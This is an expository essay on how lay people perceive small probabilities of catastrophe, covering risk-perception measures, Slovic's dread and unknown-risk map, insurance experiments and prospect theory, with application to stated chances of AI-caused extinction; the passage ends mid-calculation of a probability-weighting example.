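# How lay people perceive small probabilities of catastrophe

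## Stated probabilities and how reactions to them are measured

A stated probability is the number in a sentence such as "there is a 10 percent chance that this will happen". Psychologists study how people without technical training interpret such sentences when the possible event is an illness, a flood or something much worse. People's reactions are often out of proportion to the number, so that a probability ten times larger doesn't cause about ten times the concern. How far out of proportion they are depends on what the study measures, the form of the number, and whether the listener has another number to compare it with.

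Some AI researchers publicly give estimates from 1 to 20 percent for the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe is called their p(doom).

Most experiments on small probabilities concern more ordinary harms, and their methods are easiest to explain with one of those.

### Recall, perceived probability, worry and choice

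Suppose a researcher tells a volunteer that a drug has a 10 percent chance of causing permanent hearing loss. She can test recall by taking the information sheet away and asking what the number was. She can measure perceived probability by asking how likely hearing loss seems, on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely" or from 1 to 10. She can ask how worried the volunteer would be. She can also ask whether the volunteer would take the drug, or the most they would pay for an equally good drug without the side effect. Economists call that amount willingness to pay.

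A person's answer to one of these questions can easily be a poor guide to their other answers. A nervous flyer can state the odds of a crash, agree that a crash is very unlikely, buy a ticket and still spend the whole flight in dread. A researcher who asked her about everything except worry would conclude that she was calm.

Recall is the least informative of the four measures. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, give the example of the R number, the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Remembering "4" is no use to people who don't understand that an R of 4 means fast, exponential growth. Perfect recall isn't always necessary either. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* scored exact and approximate recall separately, which seems right because someone who heard 11.3 percent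 and remembers "about 11" remembers enough for most decisions.

Perceived probability and worry are harder to keep apart, partly because researchers have used "risk perception" for both. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) reviewed 161 articles on presenting health probabilities to patients and other lay audiences. They classified answers about how large the chance seemed as "probability perceptions" and answers about concern as "probability feelings". So a report that a message "raised perceived risk" may mean that people thought the event more likely or that it bothered them more, and the reader has to check the question to find out which. Answers also depend on the scale. A study of avalanche warnings in Scotland, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, analysed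 percentage estimates separately from frequency estimates because the two kinds of question draw different answers.

There is less evidence about choices, which are what most people care about in the end. Of the findings that Ancker and colleagues tabulated, 282 concern perceptions or feelings and only 67 concern intentions or behaviour. They judged the evidence that presentation changes perceptions to be far stronger than the evidence that it changes what people do, and they noted that many communication studies measure a short-term response instead of later behaviour. Willingness to pay has one advantage over the other measures because dollars have a natural zero and can double. But it depends on how much money a person has, and people may spend imaginary money more freely than their own.

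### Expected value, and reasons to depart from it

Anyone who calls a reaction out of step with a number needs some idea of what "in step" would be. The usual benchmark is expected value: multiply each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Take a cyclist with a $200 bicycle and a 10 percent chance of losing it to a thief this year. Her expected loss is

0.10 × $200 + 0.90 × $0 = $20.

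The expected loss is $2 at a 1 percent chance and $40 at a 20 percent chance. If she goes by expected value alone, she will pay up to $20 for a year's perfect protection when the chance is 10 percent, and up to $2 when it is 1 percent. Doubling either the probability or the price of the bicycle doubles these amounts. Raftery (2014), in *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts*, states the general rule from decision theory, which is to choose the action with the smallest expected loss.

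People may have good reasons to depart from this benchmark, most obviously that some losses are ruinous. Losing $200 is a nuisance for most people, while losing a house can wreck a life. A family that pays more than its expected loss to eliminate the risk of losing its house isn't making an arithmetical mistake.

Other people object to the averaging itself. Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains this objection in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, its 2001 account of how it makes decisions. Weighing only costs against benefits puts no upper limit on risk, but HSE believes that society regards some consequences as too extreme to accept "however small the likelihood". It adds that some people consider certain hazards morally unacceptable in themselves.

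Agreeing on the size of a loss can also be difficult. Raftery describes how the International Whaling Commission set hunting quotas for Inuit communities in the Arctic. To minimise expected loss, its scientists would have had to weigh the harm to the bowhead stock from killing one whale against the benefit to the community, and they did not think agreement on this was possible. They instead chose a quota low enough that the chance of the stock shrinking was at most 5 percent. This rule uses a probability carefully without calculating an expected loss.

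Extinction raises all of these difficulties together. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of everyone dying has an expected toll of 80 million deaths. In this simplified case, however, either everyone dies or nobody does, so a toll of 80 million is not a possible outcome. The figure also leaves out future generations, and people differ widely in how much they value them. A person whose concern doesn't track expected value is therefore not necessarily making an error. Evidence of error has to come from elsewhere, for instance from people who give different answers to the same chance when only the wording changes, or who prefer the worse of two options after seeing both.

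There is no benchmark for how much worry should rise with the stated probability. On a scale that stops at 7, someone who answered 3 can't report being ten times as worried. A study can still establish whether worry rises at all as the stated probability rises, and how large the rise is compared with the ordinary differences between people.

### Comparing people and comparing answers

Researchers can test whether a 20 percent chance worries people more than a 10 percent chance in two basic ways. In a between-subjects comparison, they randomly split volunteers into two groups, tell one group 10 percent and the other 20 percent, and compare the groups' average worry. Neither group knows that the other saw a different number. In a within-subjects comparison, each volunteer rates their worry about both probabilities, and the researchers compare each person's two answers.

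The within-subjects design is the more sensitive of the two because it compares each person's ratings with one another, which removes the effect of differences in how much people worry in general. But a participant who sees 10 percent and then 20 percent can tell that the question is about the difference, and will probably give the larger number a higher rating just to be consistent. The order of the two numbers may also matter, so careful researchers vary it.

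Between-subjects and within-subjects designs answer different questions, so neither is correct in general. Someone who hears a single figure on the evening news is like a between-subjects volunteer, while someone who reads that one expert says 1 percent and another says 20 percent is closer to a within-subjects one. People can rank two chances correctly when they see them side by side, yet react to each in much the same way when they see it alone.

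Averages by themselves don't reveal whether a difference is large. Half a point on a seven-point worry scale is a lot if nearly everyone answers 4, and not much if the answers run from 1 to 7. An effect size deals with this by dividing the difference between the two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average. The version called Hedges' g is

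g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the two groups' averages, s is the standard deviation pooled across both groups, and J is a correction that keeps small studies from overstating the effect. J is roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N participants in all, which comes to 0.96 for 20 people and over 0.99 for 200. Suppose 200 volunteers take part, the group that heard 20 percent averages 4.4 on worry, the group that heard 10 percent averages 4.0, and the standard deviation is 1.6. Then g is about 0.25.

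By convention, an effect size (g) of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the answers follow a bell curve and g is 0.2, about 58 percent of the more worried group lie above the other group's average, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. When g is 0.5, about 69 percent do. The two groups overlap heavily in both cases. A statistically significant effect can still be too small to matter, because a study with enough volunteers can detect very slight differences.

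### One chance in several notations

A researcher who states a probability has to write it down somehow, and the options are arithmetically equal.

| Percentage | "1 in N" | "N in 100" | "N in 1,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 10 in 1,000 |
| 10 percent | 1 in 10 | 10 in 100 | 100 in 1,000 |
| 20 percent | 1 in 5 | 20 in 100 | 200 in 1,000 |

As the danger grows, the number that changes gets smaller in the "1 in N" column and larger in every other column. This difference alone could mislead an inattentive reader, and Schneider and colleagues point out that equal chances can feel unequal when written in different notations.

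Moving between the columns takes numeracy, the skill of understanding and using numbers, including probabilities. Researchers usually test it with short problems. The 20-item test in *Heuristics and biases* includes converting ratios to percentages and deciding whether 2/20 or 3/40 is the better chance. The answer is 2/20, which is 10 percent, even though 3/40, which is 7.5 percent, has the larger numerator. Some studies ask people to rate their own ability, which is quicker, but *Understanding Health Risk Comprehension* cautions that self-ratings may be a poor substitute for testing.

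Numeracy in this sense goes beyond arithmetic. *Individual differences in competent consumer choice* defines it as including the ability to "attach meaning to numbers". *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency* notes that this meaning depends on the setting, since 10 percent may be good in a pay rise and bad in a risk of disease. Highly educated people also have trouble with numerical information. An experiment that reports only the average reaction may therefore be mixing people who converted the number in their heads with people who reacted to the digits as written.

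Even a numerate person can misread a percentage that lacks a reference class, the group of cases it is a percentage of. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, describe a doctor who warns that an antidepressant carries a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. The doctor means 30 to 50 percent of patients, but some patients take it to mean 30 percent of their own sexual encounters. They recommend always stating which people the figure covers and over what time, as in "every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes".

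Nobody can follow that advice for human extinction, because there aren't a hundred Earths of which ten will perish. A 10 percent p(doom) expresses how strongly someone believes that a single event will happen, and much of the uncertainty in it is what Trevena and colleagues call epistemic (from lack of knowledge) rather than aleatory (from chance in the events themselves). "10 in 100" is still a legitimate way to write the number, but the listener has to imagine the hundred, so results from experiments on drug side effects, where the hundred patients are real, may not carry over perfectly.

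### In what sense these chances are small

Probabilities of 1, 10 and 20 percent all lie in the bottom fifth of the scale, and people describe them in much the same way in everyday language. Schneider and colleagues note that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assigns fixed ranges to its probability words, uses "unlikely" for anything from 0 to 33 percent. That range includes all three probabilities.

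Safety regulators work with far smaller chances, often one in a million. HSE considers an individual risk of death of one in a million per year very low, and uses it as a guideline for the boundary below which a risk is "broadly acceptable" and HSE would not usually ask for more to be done. In the United States, the federal clean-up rule for contaminated sites (eCFR, *Remedial investigation/feasibility study and selection of remedy*) uses a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of cancer as its "point of departure" where other standards are missing or too weak, within a range that goes up to one in 10,000. In an air pollution case, the D.C. Circuit (2008), a federal appeals court, noted that the Environmental Protection Agency regards the upper end of that range, 100 in a million, as "presumptively acceptable".

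A 1 percent probability is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million benchmark, 10 percent is 100,000 times, and 20 percent is 200,000 times. Open University's *Communicating risk* compares one in a million to about 30 seconds in a year. On the same scale, 1 percent is over three and a half days and 20 percent is 73 days.

The benchmark deserves some suspicion. According to a trade article from NMFRC, a metal-finishing resource centre, the reviewers Kelly and Cardon traced the American figure to a level the Food and Drug Administration had adopted for drug residues in animals, as a stand-in for "essentially zero". They called the figure arbitrary, and none of the officials they contacted at agencies using it knew where it came from. It's a convention about which risks regulators may ignore, so a risk above it isn't necessarily alarming.

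The periods need to match as well. HSE's figure is per year and the American one is per lifetime, while a p(doom) often covers several decades or has no stated period. Spread evenly over fifty years, a 1 percent chance is about 1 in 5,000 a year. That is 200 times HSE's one-in-a-million boundary, whereas the unadjusted 1 percent would be 10,000 times the boundary. It is still twice the 1 in 10,000 a year that HSE treats as the highest risk that should be imposed on members of the public for the wider good. By coincidence, HSE also regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year, but it wrote that criterion for chemical plants and similar sites and warns against applying it to very different risks.

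A listener who finds 1 percent small can also cite HSE, which puts the background risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, at about 1 in 100 a year. Most people manage not to think about that risk. But those deaths happen one at a time, while a catastrophe would kill many people at once.

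## Rating hazards by dread and unfamiliarity

In the 1970s, psychologists tried to explain why some technologies alarmed the public more than their death tolls seemed to justify. One question they asked was whether people fear a hazard more because it could kill many at once. For regulators, the practical version of the question was how safe a technology has to be.

In 1969, the American engineer Chauncey Starr used historical figures on risks and benefits to estimate how much risk people accept. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein explain in *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* that Starr assumed society had already reached a roughly optimal balance between the two by trial and error. He concluded that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from a voluntary activity, such as skiing, than from an involuntary hazard, such as food preservatives, that brings the same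 benefit. Slovic, Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and two colleagues, Read and Combs, doubted Starr's assumptions and asked people directly. They published the results in 1978 as "How Safe Is Safe Enough?"

### Thirty hazards and nine scales

The participants were 76 members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. Fischhoff's team described the League, a civic organisation, as generally liberal and environmentally minded. The participants judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, swimming, smoking, handguns, police work, surgery, vaccinations, pesticides, commercial aviation and nuclear power.

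Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the study with instructions as close to the original as they could make them, so their account shows how the task worked. Some participants judged only the benefits of the 30 items, and others judged only the risk of dying from them. The risk group ranked the items, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the rest relative to it, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky. Everyone then decided whether each item's current risk was acceptable and, if it wasn't, how many times safer the item would have to be.

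Finally, everyone rated all 30 items on nine seven-point scales. The table shows the ends of each scale and the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants gave nuclear power, X-rays and all 30 items in 2013.

| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.1 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Delay | immediate | delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 | 3.6 |
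| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| Scientific knowledge | known precisely | not known | 2.5 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.2 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Catastrophic potential | kills one at a time | kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Dread | people are calm about it | people dread it | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
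| Severity | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Both nuclear power and X-rays involve radiation, and the participants thought science understood their risks about equally well. But they considered nuclear power far more catastrophic, dreaded and deadly.

None of the nine scales measures how likely people think a mishap is. The severity scale comes closest, but it measures how likely they think death is once a mishap has happened.

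### How nine scales became two dimensions

Ratings on the nine scales overlap a good deal. For instance, hazards that people call voluntary also tend to be ones they call controllable and well known. Fischhoff's team therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that replaces many overlapping measures with a few underlying dimensions, or factors.

They began by averaging the ratings across participants, which left a table of 30 hazards by nine scales. They then calculated how closely each pair of scales rose and fell together across the hazards. From these correlations the method finds a weighted sum,

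F = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉,

where each z is a hazard's rating on one scale, measured in standard deviations from that scale's average, and each w is a weight. The method picks the weights that make F capture as much as possible of the variation among hazards. It then finds another weighted sum, uncorrelated with F, that captures as much as possible of what is left. The correlation between a scale and a factor is called the scale's loading.

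In the 1978 study, the first factor accounted for 59 percent of the variation in the nine ratings and the second for 21 percent. Involuntariness, newness and both kinds of ignorance all had loadings of nearly 0.9 on the first factor, and severity had a loading of 0.91 on the second. The dread scale loaded on both, at 0.67 and 0.60, so the factors separated dread from unfamiliarity less cleanly than in the usual summary. Fischhoff's team called the factors "technological risk" and "severity", and the names "unknown risk" and "dread risk" came later.

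The two percentages measure how well two dimensions summarise the nine ratings, not how well those dimensions predict perceived risk (the score on the scale that started at 10). In 1978 perceived risk had a correlation of 0.64 with dread but below 0.1 with both newness and involuntariness, so the League members did not simply consider new things dangerous.

### Slovic's map of 81 hazards

Slovic extended the approach to 81 hazards and drew the best-known version of the resulting map in *Perception of risk* (1987). One axis is dread risk, which combines lack of control, a gut feeling of dread, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. The other is unknown risk, which combines unobservable effects, delayed effects, newness, and poor understanding by scientists and by the people exposed.

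Slovic and colleagues list hazards from each corner of a map with these two axes:

| | Better known | Less known |
|---|---|---|
| More dreaded | coal mining, nerve gas, dams, commercial aviation | nuclear reactors, radioactive waste, DNA technology, orbiting satellites |
| Less dreaded | bicycles, cars, power mowers, recreational boating | microwave ovens, contraceptives, water chlorination, antibiotics |

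Dread risk predicted lay people's views better than unfamiliarity did. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people considered it, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

Unknown risk seems to matter more for how people interpret an accident. Slovic and colleagues asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents, some with familiar causes and some that pointed to a wider problem. A bus that skids on ice reveals little about other buses, but a crash caused by badly designed steering in a new car model is bad news for everyone who owns one. The number of deaths affected how much grief the women attributed to an accident, but not how worried they expected to be or how much effort they thought prevention deserved. Those answers depended mostly on how much the accident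 revealed.

This result is suggestive at best because it comes from only 21 participants, but a study of 78 students gave a similar one. For each of 30 hazards, the students rated how far an accident that killed one or two people would serve as a warning of worse to come. The ratings correlated 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. Slovic and colleagues use this finding to explain the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Nobody died immediately, and experts expected few if any later cancer deaths, yet the accident led to stricter regulation and higher costs across the industry.

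### A low death toll and a high risk rating

Nuclear power is in the dreaded and unknown corner of the map, and it is also the best example of a risk rating that differs from a numerical estimate of the risk. In *Rating the Risks*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein compared experts with three lay groups: League members, students, and members of the Active Club, a business and professional organisation. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power the riskiest of the 30 items. The Active Club ranked it eighth, and the experts ranked it much lower than the lay groups did.

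The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' risk ratings followed these estimates so closely that the experts seemed to equate risk with annual deaths. Lay people's ratings were only moderately related to the estimates.

When asked to estimate annual deaths instead of "risk", lay people give answers fairly similar to the technical estimates. Fischhoff and his colleagues found that even people strongly opposed to nuclear power expected it to kill very few people in an average year. Their risk ratings did not match their own death estimates or the experts'.

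The main explanation was how bad participants thought a disastrous year would be. The researchers asked them how many times more deaths such a year would bring than an average one, then multiplied the answer by their estimate of deaths in an average year. For nuclear power, almost 40 percent of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths if the next year were disastrous, and over 25 percent expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a large official assessment, estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and put the odds against it at about 2,000,000 to 1 in a given year with 100 reactors running.

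This doesn't show that lay people were irrational. Suppose a power station has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people, and otherwise kills nobody. Its expected toll is 10 deaths a year, but in nearly every year the actual toll is zero. Someone can consistently say that the station kills nobody in an ordinary year and that it is very dangerous. If she is asked about an "average year", she can easily take that to mean a typical year, which leaves out the accident that worries her.

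*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that many opponents of nuclear power also thought a serious reactor accident was likely within their lifetimes and could kill hundreds of thousands of people or even millions. Anyone who believes that has good reason to rate nuclear power as very risky, whether or not they dread it. The experts' figures were open to dispute too. A review of the Reactor Safety Study concluded that the study had understated the uncertainty in its estimates, though the reviewers could not say by how much.

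The nuclear case shows that perceived risk can diverge from annual deaths, but it does not show that people ignore probability. *Rating the Risks* reports that the League members' and students' risk ratings were almost perfectly predictable from the combination of dread, lethality, and their own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years.

More importantly for the question of stated probabilities, the participants supplied those numbers themselves. The researchers didn't tell one group that the chance of a meltdown was 1 percent and another that it was 10 percent. They also didn't sample the general public. *Images of disaster*, which investigated attitudes among some of the antinuclear public, likewise took most of its data from a survey at the University of Oregon and another of League members.

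Telling people that a catastrophe is very unlikely might not reassure them. Slovic and colleagues argue that people judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, and that merely discussing a remote danger makes it easier to imagine. They describe an engineer who defends burying nuclear waste in a salt bed by going through all the ways radioactivity could escape and explaining why each is improbable. His audience may leave thinking that more could go wrong than they had realised. Slovic and colleagues offered this as an example and did not test it in an experiment, but it suggests that a speaker who quotes a low probability of disaster has to describe the disaster first.

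### The same hazards in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 75 who were reading the instructions. Of these, 33 judged risks and 42 judged benefits. The participants came from across the country and were more varied than the League members, though they leaned Democratic.

The order of the hazards changed little in 35 years. The rank correlation between the 1978 and 2013 risk ratings was 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical order. Handguns now had the highest average rating, 77, ahead of nuclear power at 64. Factor analysis again produced two factors, which accounted for 84 percent of the variation in the nine ratings. Dread risk accounted for 37 percent, up from 21 percent in 1978, and now included involuntariness and lack of control, which had previously belonged to the other factor.

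Nuclear power moved further than most other items. In 1978 it was far from the others on both dimensions, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth of 30 on unknown risk. It was still highly dreaded, and its rating for catastrophic potential had fallen by less than half a point. People can evidently get used to a technology and still dread it. Fox-Glassman and Weber caution that both samples were too small to compare such changes statistically.

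The direction of the effect of unknown risk is more surprising. When Fox-Glassman and Weber predicted perceived risk from the two factors, they obtained

perceived risk = 35.3 − 4.48 × (unknown risk) + 4.36 × (dread risk).

This equation explains about 60 percent of the variation in average perceived risk among the hazards. The minus sign means that better known hazards received higher risk ratings. This does not show that unfamiliarity itself lowers perceived risk, because the unknown factor in this sample also included non-fatal consequences. The hazards at the unknown end included food colouring and food preservatives, which hardly anyone expects to be fatal. Very few of the 30 items were both poorly understood and likely to kill, so the list is a weak guide to how people perceive such hazards.

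In 1978, participants tended to want more safety for the hazards they rated as riskier, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.75 in the two groups. In 2013 the corresponding correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant. Handguns had the highest risk rating, yet on average participants judged their current risk to be about acceptable. That average may hide disagreement, because people who want handguns made much safer and people who would tolerate more risk cancel each other out.

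### What averages hide

Cancelling out is part of a wider problem with this research. Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, has argued that averaged data greatly overstate how much the two dimensions explain. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose people's ratings of both dread and risk reflect a hazard's true standing plus random personal error, and that the error has four times the variance of the true standing. Across many hazards, one person's dread and risk ratings will have a correlation of only

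1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2.

Averaging over 75 people divides the variance of the error by 75, and the correlation between the averages is

1 / (1 + 4/75) ≈ 0.95.

Both figures are correct. The averages show a real pattern in how a group ranks hazards, but each person's judgements follow that pattern much less closely than the averages suggest.

Slovic and colleagues had themselves looked at individual differences in the 1980s, going back to the ratings of 95 lay people. For each hazard, they checked whether people who rated it higher on a given characteristic also considered it riskier than other people did. For most of the nine characteristics, they did not. The average correlation between catastrophic potential and perceived risk was just 0.11. The correlations were somewhat stronger for dread, reaching at least 0.20 for 13 of the 30 hazards, and for severity, which reached that level for 22. But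 a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4 percent of the differences between people. The researchers claimed only "modest support" for applying their theory to individuals.

They countered that tests on individuals are bound to look weak. Individual ratings contain careless mistakes that averaging removes, and some people avoid the ends of a scale while others use them freely. Agreement also weakens the results, because if everyone in a sample dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't explain why some rate it riskier than others. They pointed to a 1982 study by Gardner and colleagues that dealt with this problem by recruiting people likely to disagree, including Sierra Club members, carwash attendants, Rotary Club members and nuclear engineers. Gardner's team surveyed 367 people and found many of the same relationships for nuclear power that earlier studies had found across hazards.

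The individual correlations remain low, although these replies explain why. The two dimensions explain well why a group considers nuclear power riskier than bicycles, but they are much less useful for predicting which of two neighbours will be more afraid of nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that their averaged results have this limitation.

### Where AI would fall, and what to expect from a stated chance of extinction

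The AI that people use every day and a future superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would probably sit at different places on the map. The placements here are inferences from the wording of the scales, not survey results.

People who use a chatbot to draft letters choose to do so, can stop at any time, and probably think of its harms as affecting one person at a time. This suggests that they would rate it low on dread risk. Their rating on unknown risk is harder to guess, because daily use makes a technology familiar, but some of its effects may be delayed or hard to observe. The nearest comparison may be microwave ovens and contraceptives, which people in the early studies considered poorly understood but not dreadful. Not all current AI would belong in this group, since job applicants, for example, have little choice about whether an employer uses AI to reject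 them.

A superintelligence that could cause extinction would probably be rated close to the worst possible on nearly every scale. The people exposed to it would not have chosen the risk and could not avoid it through personal skill. It would be new, it could kill everyone, and nobody has observed one. These ratings would put it in the same corner of high dread and high unfamiliarity as nuclear reactors, and probably further out. As people get used to chatbots, current AI could seem more familiar, as happened with nuclear power, without making superintelligence any less dreaded.

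People may not distinguish chatbots from superintelligence, however. Slovic and colleagues describe a suggestion by the psychologists Johnson and Tversky that people react to a new risk according to what it resembles. After someone poisoned capsules of the painkiller Tylenol, fear seemed to spread to other over-the-counter medicines but not to foods, which are also easy to tamper with. Similarly, people may be somewhat calm about superintelligence if it seems like a better chatbot, or dread it if it seems more like a nuclear weapon. When a survey question mentions only "AI", some respondents may rate chatbots and others superintelligence, so the average could fall at a point on the map that describes neither.

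The nine scales don't measure how likely a catastrophe is, and extinction is equally fatal, catastrophic and involuntary whether its chance is 1, 10 or 20 percent. If dread drives the reaction, people who picture a superintelligence should rate the risk as high when they hear 1 percent and only slightly higher when they hear 20 percent, although the expected death toll is twenty times larger. People who picture a chatbot should give lower ratings at all three probabilities. What a listener imagines should therefore affect the rating more than whether the speaker says 10 or 20 percent. Hearing several experts give figures as far apart as 1 and 20 percent might also raise the hazard's score on unknown risk, because it suggests that scientists don't know the answer.

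This prediction is tentative because it applies a pattern in averages across hazards to different probabilities of a single hazard. It would be wrong if people told that the chance of extinction is 1 percent and a separate group told 20 percent gave extinction the same dread ratings but differed sharply in how much they worried.

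## Insuring against a rare large loss

People who rated hazards such as nuclear power had to estimate the likelihood of a disaster themselves. In an insurance experiment, the researcher states the probability and size of a loss, and participants decide how much they would pay to avoid it. Their answers are in dollars, so the researcher can compare them with the expected loss.

### Bids that split at 1 percent

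*Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993) reports two experiments with real money. Participants bid for insurance over many rounds, so they could learn from what happened. In the first experiment the loss was always $4, and its probability ranged from 1 to 90 percent. The average bid was close to the expected loss at every probability except the lowest. At 1 percent, where the expected loss was 4 cents, some participants bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents.

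Four cents is so little that those bids could have reflected indifference. In the second experiment, McClelland and his colleagues kept the probability at 1 percent and raised the loss to $40. The bids split the same way, and the split lasted through 50 rounds.

Fifty rounds give participants little experience of a loss that has a 1 percent chance of occurring in each round. If the rounds were independent, the probability of getting through all 50 without a loss was 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61 percent, so a participant who always bid nothing would probably have had no reason to regret it.

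An average hides this kind of split. Suppose ten people face a 1 percent chance of losing $40. Five bid nothing and five bid 80 cents. The average bid is 40 cents, exactly the expected loss, although half the group ignored the risk and the other half offered to pay double. Now suppose the chance rises to 2 percent and the average bid rises to 80 cents. The five people who were already bidding may have doubled their bids, or they may have stayed at 80 cents while the other five started bidding 80 cents too. The average is the same in both cases, so we can tell only from the individual bids whether anyone scaled their bid to the probability.

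The split also appears when large sums are at stake. In an experiment reported in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012), many participants would pay nothing to insure against very unlikely losses, and many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probability was ambiguous instead of exact, fewer people refused to pay, and those willing to pay offered more. In the ambiguous condition, what participants would pay depended much more on how worried they were than on how likely they thought the loss was, and multiplying the probability by 1,000 had almost no effect.

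McClelland and his colleagues thought their results matched the way people react to rare hazards outside the laboratory, either dismissing them or worrying too much. For example, some people put a very high value on avoiding small risks from hazardous waste, while many refuse insurance against larger risks from floods. This comparison is looser than the laboratory one because it involves two hazards that people dread to different degrees, whereas the laboratory bidders disagreed about the same hazard.

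### Whether people underinsure rare losses

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (Slovic and colleagues, 1977) describes a series of laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One might expect this result, given how many people bid nothing against a rare loss.

Standard economic theory predicts the opposite for a cautious person. A 1 percent chance of losing $60 and a 10 percent chance of losing $6 have the same expected loss, 60 cents. But the first loss is ten times as large, so a cautious person should be willing to pay more to avoid that risk. Slovic and his colleagues discussed two explanations. Each extra dollar of loss may hurt less than the one before, which would make losing $60 less than ten times as bad as losing $6. Or people may not protect themselves against losses whose probability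 is below some threshold.

Other economists later wondered whether the result depended on how the experiments worked. They repeated the task, in which participants imagined drawing orange and white balls from baskets and tried to finish with as few negative points as possible. The experimenter told participants that nothing was at stake. The economists also designed a version in which people could lose money they had earned. Participants first took a quiz on current events, history and geography, and all but one earned $60. They then decided whether to buy insurance at stated prices in 18 gambles, where an orange ball meant losing some or all of the quiz money. Only one gamble counted, and the experimenter picked it at random after everyone had finished, so participants had a reason to take all 18 seriously.

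The economists held constant both the expected loss and the ratio of the insurance price to the expected loss. People then bought more insurance against the less likely losses, the reverse of the 1977 result. The economists concluded that if people underinsure against real catastrophes, the cause must be something other than the low probability.

I think this result is consistent with the split bids, because we can't tell from a yes-or-no purchase at a fixed price how much more the buyers would have paid or how firmly the others refused.

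 The losses were also no larger than $60, which is very different from losing a house.

Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that people may fail to insure against rare losses because finding out the true probability takes time and effort. They assume that people would weigh costs and benefits sensibly if they knew the odds. But a homeowner who suspects that the risk is tiny may decide that it isn't worth investigating, and so never compare policies. *Insurance Decision-Making For Rare Events* describes a web experiment that removed this obstacle. Participants were told the probability of a hurricane and the resulting losses, and that neither would change from one period to the next. Sixty-three percent of them made choices consistent with standard theory, although some may have reached those choices by another rule.

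Outside the laboratory, too, people who are told a probability don't have to look it up. Someone who hears on the news that a disaster has a 10 percent chance of happening still has to decide whether to believe the figure.

### Probability weighting

Many people pay more than the expected loss to avoid a rare loss. The best-known explanation comes from "Prospect Theory", a 1979 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked 72 people to choose between losing 5 for certain and a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 5,000. The expected loss is 5 either way, but 83 percent preferred the certain loss.

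Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. In general, people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. These weights are distinct from beliefs about probability, since someone can fully accept that a chance is 1 in 1,000 and still choose as if it were larger.

Prospect theory holds that people generally overweight small probabilities, but Kahneman and Tversky made an exception for the smallest ones. They wrote in 1979 that because people have trouble understanding extreme probabilities, very unlikely events are "either ignored or overweighted". This fits the insurance bids that McClelland and his colleagues collected 14 years later, but it also means that the theory has no single prediction for a chance near zero.

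In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) measured the weights with 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford. A computer showed each student a gamble, such as a 10 percent chance of losing $200, along with seven certain losses. The student chose between the gamble and each certain loss, then did the same with seven certain losses spaced more closely together. Tversky and Kahneman valued the gamble at the midpoint between the largest certain loss the student accepted and the smallest one they rejected. Every student received $25, whatever they chose.

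Tversky and Kahneman summarised the choices with the formula

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

where p is the stated probability, w(p) is its weight, and γ controls how curved the relationship is. If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. For losses, the median estimate of γ was 0.69. The weight of a 10 percent chance then takes four steps:

- 0.1^0.69 ≈ 0.204
- 0.9^0.69 ≈ 0.930
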